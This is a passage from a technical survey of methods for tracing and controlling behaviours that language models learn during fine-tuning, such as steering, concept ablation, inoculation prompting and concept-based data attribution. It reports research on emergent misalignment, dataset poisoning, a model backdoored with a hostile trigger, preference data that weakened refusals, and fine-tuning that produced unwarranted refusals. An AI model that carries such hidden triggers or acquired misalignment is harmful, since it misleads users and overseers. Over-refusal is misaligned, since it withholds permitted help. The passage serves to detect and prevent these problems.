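Chen, Arditi and colleagues call this preventative steering. If the added vector already makes the training responses likely, changing the weights to produce the trait doesn't reduce the training loss further. The table also shows why steering away from the trait could backfire, and Drake and Eberstadt found that it did when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds, while steering along random directions of the same size gave rates of 15.5–19.4%.

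Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the activations' component along a chosen direction at every training step. Training can't offset this removal as it could a fixed subtraction, because anything the weights add along that direction is also removed. Casademunt and colleagues then test the model without the removal. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method cut misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

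Nadaf's version of this experiment cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, which would be a problem if a developer wanted to keep a useful skill from the same data. Nadaf points out that the two measurements aren't independent, since both come from the same ratings of how aligned the answers are. Removing the subspace from the weight gradients instead, in a run that trained fewer matrices, had no effect, presumably because weight changes outside the subspace can still produce activations inside it.

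A prompt can serve the same purpose as the added vector. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for the unwanted trait, and the developer removes the request after training. The model can then learn to show the trait in response to the instruction rather than by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of two papers with that name, describes a small test in which the training responses were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training but hardly any briefer than before.

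However, inoculation seems to control when the trait appears more than whether the model learns it. The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code behaved normally by default, but became misaligned again when told they were evil. Even a system prompt about writing secure code brought out some misalignment.

### Side effects of preventative steering

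In the simple model, steering of the right strength prevents the whole change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering prevents much less of the change in real models. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to 89–100% on their scale. They then repeated the training with increasingly strong steering. They also measured how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest steering, and how often the models complied without steering and with the strongest steering.

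| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Compliance, sycophancy data | Compliance, hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This apparent benefit may mostly come from undoing damage done by the hallucination data, since compliance without steering was much higher after training on that data than on the sycophancy data.

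Fine-tuning the larger Qwen model on sycophancy data didn't change its compliance with HarmBench prompts, but raised its compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest, another safety test, from 42% to 59%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only capabilities would have missed this increase. Each result comes from one training run, so the small changes are hard to interpret.

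Steering a model after training also has side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) weighed the strength of the intended effect against eleven kinds of damage in two Gemma models and found that no activation-editing method was better overall than an ordinary prompt.

### Testing a preference dataset before training

The experiments so far mostly use data designed to teach one bad trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Dolci, an open dataset for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. One part contains example responses for ordinary fine-tuning, and another contains pairs of preferred and rejected responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

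They start from a standard result about training with a reward $r$ and a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. If the reward is a sum of terms for separate concepts, each term multiplies the odds of a response separately. Suppose that $\beta=1$, two answers are equally likely at first, and they differ only in that one flatters the user, which adds 1 to its reward. Training then makes the flattering answer 2.7 times as likely as the other.

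Bhalla and colleagues call the remedy "explaining away". One form of reward shaping subtracts 1 from the reward for flattering answers, which keeps the odds even. If a steering vector or prompt already makes flattery 2.7 times as likely during training, the weights don't need to change to account for it. Filtering removes the data in which flattery predicts the preferred answer. These methods all assume that the concepts are independent.

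To discover which concepts the data reward, they test SAE features:

1. Run an SAE on both responses in every pair, and group features that tend to occur together.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that occur in either response, ignoring which response was preferred. Otherwise the grouping would build in the answer.
3. Give a feature +1 if it occurs only in the preferred response, −1 if it occurs only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over each group of features.
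4. Compare the average in one group of pairs with the average in the rest of the dataset, using a test for a difference in means. Keep the result only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Suppose refusal features average −0.30 in pairs about dangerous requests and −0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.25 suggests that training on the dataset would make the model refuse such requests less often. The test compares these pairs with the others because preferred responses may activate more features everywhere, for instance by being longer. A second version groups pairs by prompt to find behaviour that is rewarded only in certain contexts.

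Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and checked whether its responses changed as predicted. The first version's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed, and the second version's explained 58%. Weaker predictions are to be expected from the second version, because many of the contexts it found make up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts came from Dolci, which makes this an easier test than predicting behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

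The tests flagged pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. As those pairs suggested, four models with 7 to 70 billion weights all refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before it on benchmarks of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals. The comparison is strong evidence that training on Dolci's preference data weakened the safeguards, but weaker evidence about which pairs were responsible.

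### Where control works and where it doesn't

To test the forms of control with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned Dolci. They rewrote 5% of the example responses to show a trait, and for 5% of the preference prompts they generated new pairs in which only the preferred response showed it. This taught Llama-3.1-8B each of five traits: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. In the goblin experiment, the model mentioned goblins in half of its responses on a set of standard benchmark tasks.

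Steering, reward shaping and inoculation prompts all reduced the traits substantially. Filtering did worse on every trait except goblins, probably because it removed single tokens, which works for a trait confined to a few words but not for one like overconfidence that is spread over whole sentences. This isn't evidence against removing whole examples, which Bhalla and colleagues didn't test. They knew which examples they had poisoned, so deleting those would have restored the clean training run.

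Token filtering worked much better on formatting such as bold type, emoji and tables, where it and reward shaping were the most reliable methods. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, since they tend to occur together. Classifiers based on SAE features were more specific but less effective, perhaps because the SAE had split a concept such as bold type into several features and the classifier used only some of them.

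Reward shaping improved refusals the most consistently, while inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement. Bhalla and colleagues first steered against refusal on the preferred responses, hoping that the model would learn to refuse more to compensate, but this weakened the steering direction itself. Steering worked only after they switched to steering towards refusal on the rejected responses, because this accounted for the refusals that the data would otherwise have taught the model to avoid.

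Rare, context-specific behaviours were the hardest to control. DPO on Dolci made the model more sycophantic about physics, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at naming the benchmark a question came from, and more likely to invent links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction increased even after the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found a much larger cluster of such texts in the earlier fine-tuning data, so by strengthening related behaviour, DPO may have amplified something the model had already learned.

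### Traits and data that the tests miss

Projection difference can test only traits for which someone has extracted a direction, and some directions are hard to extract. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure failed, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked. SAE features allow a wider search. When Wang and colleagues looked only at activations on the fine-tuning data, without using their misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activation rose most. To show that the feature affected behaviour, though, they had to steer with it and measure misalignment, which required knowing what kind of misbehaviour to measure.

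These methods may also be worse at finding accidental traits than their success on deliberately trained ones suggests. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily interpretability tools could read a deliberately trained trait depended on the training method and on how the researchers generated the data.

The meaning of a text also doesn't determine what a model will learn from it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated features that cause misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. They fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 documents, which made 21 of the 23 features more active. But training on such human-written texts produced few misaligned answers and many incoherent ones, even after they cleaned up the texts and paired them with suitable prompts. A dataset can evidently make the relevant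 features more active without producing the behaviour.

They then had a language model write new prompts and responses based on the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the prompts and responses were based on random documents. Both the content and the form of the data therefore mattered, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

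In an extreme case that Vetter and colleagues discuss, Cloud and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. A person reading such a dataset would find nothing to remove, and neither would a filter that looks for words or topics. Projection difference might still detect the hidden signal, because it measures activations instead of meaning, but only if the signal shifts activations along a direction that someone checks.

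## Fine-tuning studies: tracing learned behaviour to data through internal concepts

Projection difference helps developers screen a dataset before training. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves, they need to trace the behaviour back to the examples that caused it. The usual approach is to take one bad answer and estimate each training example's influence on the loss for that answer.

That loss is a sum over tokens, and only a few of them may express the behaviour that matters. Suppose a malicious answer has 50 tokens, of which 5 express the malice and 45 concern tax law. A harmless tax document that lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the 45 tax tokens scores 0.45. A malicious text on another subject that lowers the loss by 0.05 on each of the 5 malicious tokens scores 0.25, so the tax document ranks higher.

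Kowal and colleagues found a real case of this. A misaligned model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity verification and freedom-of-speech laws. They grouped the influential training examples by topic, and ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest. They also cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues in which BM25, a keyword-search formula, matched or beat influence methods at finding the training texts behind a fact.

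The problem depends on the task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that, for instruction tuning, the word-matching method BM25 picks out different examples from gradient-based methods. Shared wording can also cause behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), rewording the test questions lowered the rate of learned misalignment in all four models but did not eliminate it. An attribution method that ignored wording completely would miss that part of the effect.

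### Replacing the loss with a concept

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence function and changes its target. Let $a(x)$ be one layer's activations on a test text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction that stands for a concept, such as a persona vector or an SAE feature. The score is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

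The paper omits the minus sign here. With the minus sign, a positive score means that more training on $z$ should strengthen the concept, as it does for an attention head in mechanistic data attribution.

The formula still depends on the test text $x$ through the gradient of $v\cdot a(x)$. As test texts, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers that a language-model judge had rated worst for the trait, and they averaged the gradients over them.

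Three further simplifications lead to methods that need no gradients at all:

1. Treat the curvature as equal in every direction, so that $H^{-1}$ drops out. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^\top J(x)J(z)^\top g$, where $J$ describes how a text's activations respond to the weights and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to its activations.
2. Replace $J(x)J(z)^\top$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v\cdot g$. The matrix describes how much of an update made for $z$ carries over to $x$. If 90% of an update on medical advice carried over to the test answer but only 10% of an update on arithmetic did, this step would treat them as equal.
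3. Moving the activations along $-g$ makes the training response more likely. Replace $-g$ with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response. The result is projection difference.

Leaving out the model's own response as well gives $v\cdot a(z)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, so this score ignores how strongly the model's own responses already express the concept. The third step has the weakest mathematical justification, since $g$ depends on how later layers use the activations. Kowal and colleagues state it as an approximate proportionality and don't prove it.

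| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | About the same |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times as fast |

All of the savings therefore come from the approximations. The times for the two slow methods also exclude fitting the curvature.

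### Removing the high-scoring data

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. The datasets contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their effect on an "evil" or a sycophantic trait, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones, and retrained the models.

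For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could make the model considerably more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, training on the full mixture led to an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the selected subset led to a score about ten times as high.

The methods that use less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on faulty arithmetic, where projection difference also became less reliable than influence functions. This may be because the second simplification assumes that updates carry over equally well from any subject. For sycophancy, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect it had an advantage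 there because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting the model's own responses mattered more.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter did best overall. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when they kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%.

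The comparison with influence functions is good evidence that the concept improved the attribution, because both methods use the same gradients and curvature and differ only in the target. But some of the gain may come from extra information, since a persona vector is built from many contrasting examples of the trait, while the influence functions used only a few bad answers. Giving influence functions the same contrasting examples as test texts would show whether the internal direction adds anything beyond those examples.

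Kowal and colleagues also used SAE features from a Gemma model to sort Qwen's training examples into topics, then added up the influence within each topic. For the revenge question, Concept Influence ranked topics such as slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality highest. Removing whole topics also reduced the evil trait more when Concept Influence chose them. They report that the top topic under Concept Influence had almost 2,000 times the influence of the top topic under influence functions, but this ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

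### Choosing the wrong concept, or none

Concept Influence can rank the data for any direction, including an irrelevant one. Suppose training on an example raises one direction by 3 and a second by 0.1, and only the second causes the bad behaviour. Someone who chose the first direction would remove this example and see little improvement. Kowal and colleagues report no filtering runs with random or unrelated directions, so nobody knows how quickly the results worsen as the concept gets less accurate. Rankings from the three methods that use a vector generally correlated better with one another than rankings from the two gradient-free methods did with those from influence functions. The choice of vector therefore has a large effect on which examples rank highest.

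Deriving the direction from a change that has actually occurred can reduce this risk. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the language model OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They ran both models' responses to the same prompt through the pre-DPO model and took the difference in activations. They did the same for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two differences.

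Grouping prompts and pairs with high similarity revealed an unexpected fault. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an innocuous instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri built a direction from 150 prompts that showed this fault, used it to rank all 378,341 training pairs, and repeated DPO with the top 30,000 changed. Removing those pairs cut harmful responses by about 63%, to 2.9%, and swapping their preferred and rejected responses cut them by 78%, to 1.7%. Both results were better than those of LESS, a gradient-based method, and of a language model that judged the pairs directly. The ranking cost about \$30, against \$320 for LESS and \$500 for the judge. The study strongly supports attribution with activation directions because the fault arose in ordinary training data, not in data designed to cause it.

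Kowal and colleagues also tried to find a concept automatically, in a 33-million-weight model trained to give hostile responses after a trigger. They trained crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that cover several layers, and looked for features that had changed in ways that neither the new data nor the new model could explain alone. With these features as targets, Concept Influence identified the examples containing the trigger with an average precision of up to 0.946, where chance was 0.5. They didn't retrain the model to check the result. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) avoids choosing a concept by decomposing the training gradients. From 5,000 documents, it obtained 500 shared update directions, the most coherent of which corresponded to recognisable types of task.

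Accurate attribution doesn't always require an identifiable concept. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used approximate influence functions to choose data that raised or lowered emergent misalignment after retraining, but could not identify what made those examples influential. Scores for how wrong and how assertive the advice was correlated somewhat with influence, but filtering by them worked less well than filtering by influence, so these readable descriptions captured only part of what the influence scores had detected.

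### A readable model of refusal

Whether a model refuses a request may depend on many features at once. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) therefore models the behaviour of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a fitted formula that combines features, then estimates how each fine-tuning example would change the formula's coefficients.

1. Choose a layer. Removing a refusal direction at layer 10 stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse about 94% of harmless ones.
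2. Train an SAE on that layer and keep the 75 of its 12,288 features whose average activations differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.
3. Put the features' activations on a set of evaluation prompts in a matrix $X$, and the log-probabilities that the model begins its response with "I can't" in a vector $Y$. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients:
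$$W=U^{-1}X^\top Y,\qquad U=X^\top X+\lambda I.$$
4. Take one gradient step on a single fine-tuning pair, which consists of a prompt and a response. Measure the changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ on the evaluation prompts, then restore the original weights.
5. Estimate the change in the coefficients by
$$\Delta W\approx U^{-1}\big[X^\top(\Delta Y-\Delta X\,W)+\Delta X^\top(Y-XW)\big],$$
where $Y-XW$ is the regression's error on each prompt.

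The method makes two linear approximations. The formula for $\Delta W$ ignores products of small changes. $\Delta X$ comes from a linear version of the SAE's encoder, so the method can't show a feature becoming active if it was inactive before the step. Because the method considers only a single step, it also leaves out interactions between examples over a full training run.

Suppose we have one prompt, with a refusal log-probability of −6, and one feature, with an activation of 2. Without the penalty, the coefficient is −6/2 = −3. If a training pair raises the log-probability to −5.8, the coefficient rises to −2.9. If a second pair instead raises the activation to 2.2 and leaves the log-probability unchanged, the linear formula gives −2.7, close to the exact −2.73. The second pair moves the coefficient further towards refusal than the first, although it doesn't make the model more likely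 to refuse.

A pair's overall score is $\Delta W\cdot W$, which is positive if the pair reinforces the existing coefficients. In the example, both pairs have negative scores, −0.3 and −0.9, because they weaken a negative coefficient. The score's sign therefore doesn't show whether a pair moves the formula towards refusal.

The formula is a weak model of refusal. On harmful prompts alone, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. With equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, it reached 63.9%, against a baseline of 50%. With harmless prompts included, it reached 69.6%, against 68.0%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions apply to this formula, not to the full model, and that they would miss any mechanism outside the 75 features.

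The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Most of the large ones are negative, even for features that detect harmful content. Habibi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's failure to refuse such requests. One result gives this some support: the model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that most activated a feature for religious and ethnic groups, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. But the negative coefficients could also result from the form of the regression, which has no intercept and uses activations that can't be negative to predict log-probabilities that can't be positive. If every prompt had a log-probability of −28 and a feature always had an activation of 2, the fit would give that feature a coefficient of about −14 even if it were unrelated to refusal.

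The method does show side effects in detail. One training pair included a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it moved a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, but it also moved the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright permissions towards compliance. Rankings of training pairs were fairly stable between large sets of harmful prompts, with a correlation of 0.86, but much less stable between sets of 2,000.

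Habibi and colleagues then checked whether the scores could improve a fine-tuning set of 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers. An automatic rule based on the overall score removed 86 pairs. Separately, two of the researchers inspected refusals with unexpected scores and removed 34 that had not moved any relevant feature in the right direction. The table shows how a language model judged responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

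| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Share of refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Removing pairs after human review raised accuracy by 4.5 points (nine of 200 prompts) compared with using all the pairs, but accuracy was still slightly lower than without fine-tuning. All 34 removed pairs were refusals, so the remaining data had 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers. This imbalance alone could reduce unnecessary refusals. The automatic rule left a more even 53 refusals and 61 helpful answers, and hardly changed the accuracy. Habibi and colleagues used one seed and no random-removal control, and they say such controls are necessary before crediting the method. The most informative control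 would be to remove 34 random refusals. The features make the attributions easier to read, but there is no good evidence yet that they make the attributions more accurate.

### Describing helpful and harmful rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data. It writes several responses, called rollouts, to each question. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then increases the probability of rollouts that earned more reward than expected. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can also learn from rollouts that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

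In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score each rollout before the model trains on it. The score is the dot product of two gradients at the model's current parameters, one for the rollout's PPO loss and one for the average loss on a set of reference solutions. This is essentially one term of TracIn. Their method, I-PPO, discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. For example, rollouts scoring 3, 1 and −2 would receive weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

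They tested I-PPO on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B answered 55.7% of problems correctly with PPO and 68.3% with I-PPO. Discarding half of the rollouts at random did worse than I-PPO, so the scores contain useful information. The scores also give I-PPO access to worked solutions during reinforcement learning, which ordinary PPO doesn't have. The reported error estimates come from five runs of each trained model, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

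To find out what the scores were selecting, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasoning in rollouts with correct answers. In mathematics, 27.3% of Llama's negatively scored rollouts took shortcuts, compared with 11.4% of the positively scored ones. But a shortcut could be sound reasoning with few steps, as in their example of a rollout that correctly calculates that a shop with 14 cats and a 2:3 ratio of cats to dogs has 21 dogs. Since the score measures agreement with the gradient on particular reference solutions, it may have the same wording problem and partly reward rollouts for writing out the steps as those solutions do.

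They also trained an SAE with 32 features on embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, and GPT-5 described each feature based on the 15 responses that activated it most. The most common features in positively scored rollouts included step-by-step arithmetic and setting up an equation for an unknown. In negatively scored rollouts, they included misapplied percentages, a tendency to end with the answer "1", and a short calculation with its steps shown and a single final answer. The last description would also fit many good solutions.

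These features weren't used in scoring or filtering, so they can't have improved the attribution. A poor set of reference solutions would change which rollouts the model learned from, but a wrong feature label would only mislead readers. To test whether the labelled features matter, one could train one model after discarding rollouts based on a feature such as misapplied percentages, train another after discarding the same number at random, and compare the two.

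## Are joint explanations more reliable than either kind alone?

An explanation of a model is reliable if people can act on it and get the results it predicts. Four tests make this more precise:

- **Retraining.** The explanation predicts what happens when someone trains the model again on changed data.
- **Stability.** It stays much the same when only the random seed or the method's settings change.
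- **Uniqueness.** The evidence for it rules out rival explanations.
- **New cases.** It holds for inputs, datasets or models that played no part in finding it.

A method that passes one test may still fail another. For example, ranking the training texts alphabetically gives the same single list every time, but the list doesn't help predict anything. Stability and uniqueness are therefore useful only in a method that also predicts accurately.

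### Data without mechanism

Koh and Liang's early success at predicting the effects of retraining came from a network of about 2,600 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) got a similar result with a network of that size on handwritten digits, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between predicted and actual changes in loss. With ResNet-50, a much deeper network, the correlation was 0.22. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. In the digit network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and was much lower for low-scoring training images than for top-ranked ones.

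The retraining may be partly at fault. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15, but they also found that two more passes through the full training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later returned to these experiments and examined the metrics and procedures for validating influence functions.

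The fullest reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, who divided the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining normally starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
2. Damping penalises that move.
3. Most models stop training before they reach a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
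4. The formula is a linear approximation.
5. The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three caused most of the mismatch in every model Bae and colleagues tried. These three are differences between what the formula estimates and what it was compared with, and only the last two are errors in the estimate itself. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a local target that matches what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues later adopted this interpretation, in which the model's weights and outputs have to stay close to what they were. The table shows how well influence scores correlated with each kind of result on handwritten digits.

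| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Local target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from removing just 20 random training examples, so the low figures are noisy, but the gap between the last column and the others is too large to be chance. The gap shows that influence functions are valid as a calculation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have been like without the data, which is what the retraining test measures.

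Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples, but this only partly solves the problem, because Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation got sharply worse as they removed more examples.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results for language models to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, which concerns changes in weights. Better computation could reduce the approximation errors but can't fix the problem with the definition. Knowing the mechanism might help with that problem.

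In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a test whose right answer they knew in advance. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Then they ranked the training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version of each item than a wrong one ("The boy hurt herself"), and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

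With the best method, the share was as high as 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives. For facts it was at most 35%. BM25, the keyword-search formula, found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on one other grammatical rule and did worse on everything else. These results all come from one training seed.

A low share doesn't always mean that attribution failed. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were less directly related to the rule. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn to write "himself". The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects (Paris, say, but not France), and only 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that support facts also lowered accuracy on those facts by just three or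 four percentage points, so perhaps the model had learned much of this from indirect evidence, though we can't tell from the influence scores alone.

### Mechanism without data

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, that editing the chosen component is necessary, or that it is the best one to edit. If changing a fact works at layer 6, it might work just as well at layer 12, and editing only layer 6 can't rule that out.

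How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In a related dispute, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the model normally works. Wu and colleagues replied that their explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues regard this as a disagreement about goals. The reply is fair if the goal is control, but it means accepting that the explanation may not be unique.

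Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that gave the right answer on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed every causal test, including perfect mappings for both.

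Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. These counts treat circuits that differ by a single connection as separate, so they overstate the number of distinct explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so their mechanisms may be less ambiguous, but nobody can check this by enumerating the circuits in a network that size.

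Explanations built from SAE features have a further problem, which *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) traced to the SAE's cutoff for which features are active. An attribution graph estimates how changing one feature would change the features in a later layer. In the SAEs Li studied, only the highest-scoring features are active (for example, 16 of 32,768 in Pythia-70M). The usual graph assumes the same features stay active after an intervention. But in the public SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

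Choosing the active features again after the predicted change fixed most of this. The median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li then used both sets of predicted feature values to predict how far the intervention would shift the model's preference for the correct verb form. The more accurate values gave worse predictions, with a mean error of 0.285 against 0.146 for the less accurate ones. Predicting no change would have given 0.237. The features that switch on or off imply a larger change than the model undergoes, and the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. This was one task and one pair of SAEs, but it clearly shows that describing features more accurately can make predictions of behaviour worse.

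The graphs also failed the stability test. When Li translated a graph from one SAE to another trained with a different seed, the translation recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared size) using all of the second SAE's features, but 47% using only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the activation cutoff reversed 73% of that drop, while adding back a random 10% reversed 11%. Both SAEs describe the same language model, so none of this instability comes from the model.

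### The case for joining them

Evidence about data can rule out explanations that evidence about mechanism does not, and vice versa. Suppose an attribution method ranks the training sentence "The boy hurt his knee" as highly influential on the model's prediction of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". The reason may be that both sentences train one mechanism for matching pronouns to nouns, or just that both contain the words "The boy hurt". If disabling the attention heads that match pronouns to nouns damages the predictions of both "his" and "himself", the first explanation becomes much more likely.

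Training data can also be used to test a mechanistic explanation. Suppose two groups of heads could each produce a behaviour on their own, and certain texts train only the first group. If retraining without those texts removes the behaviour but leaves the second group intact, the model was not relying on the second group. Chen and colleagues have done half of such a test. Their retraining experiments on induction heads show that data chosen for its effect on a head does change that head.

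Data attribution only helps separate rival mechanisms when they depend on different data. The XOR network learned from four combinations of inputs, plus some noise, and all 85 circuits come from those four, so data attribution provides almost no way to tell them apart.

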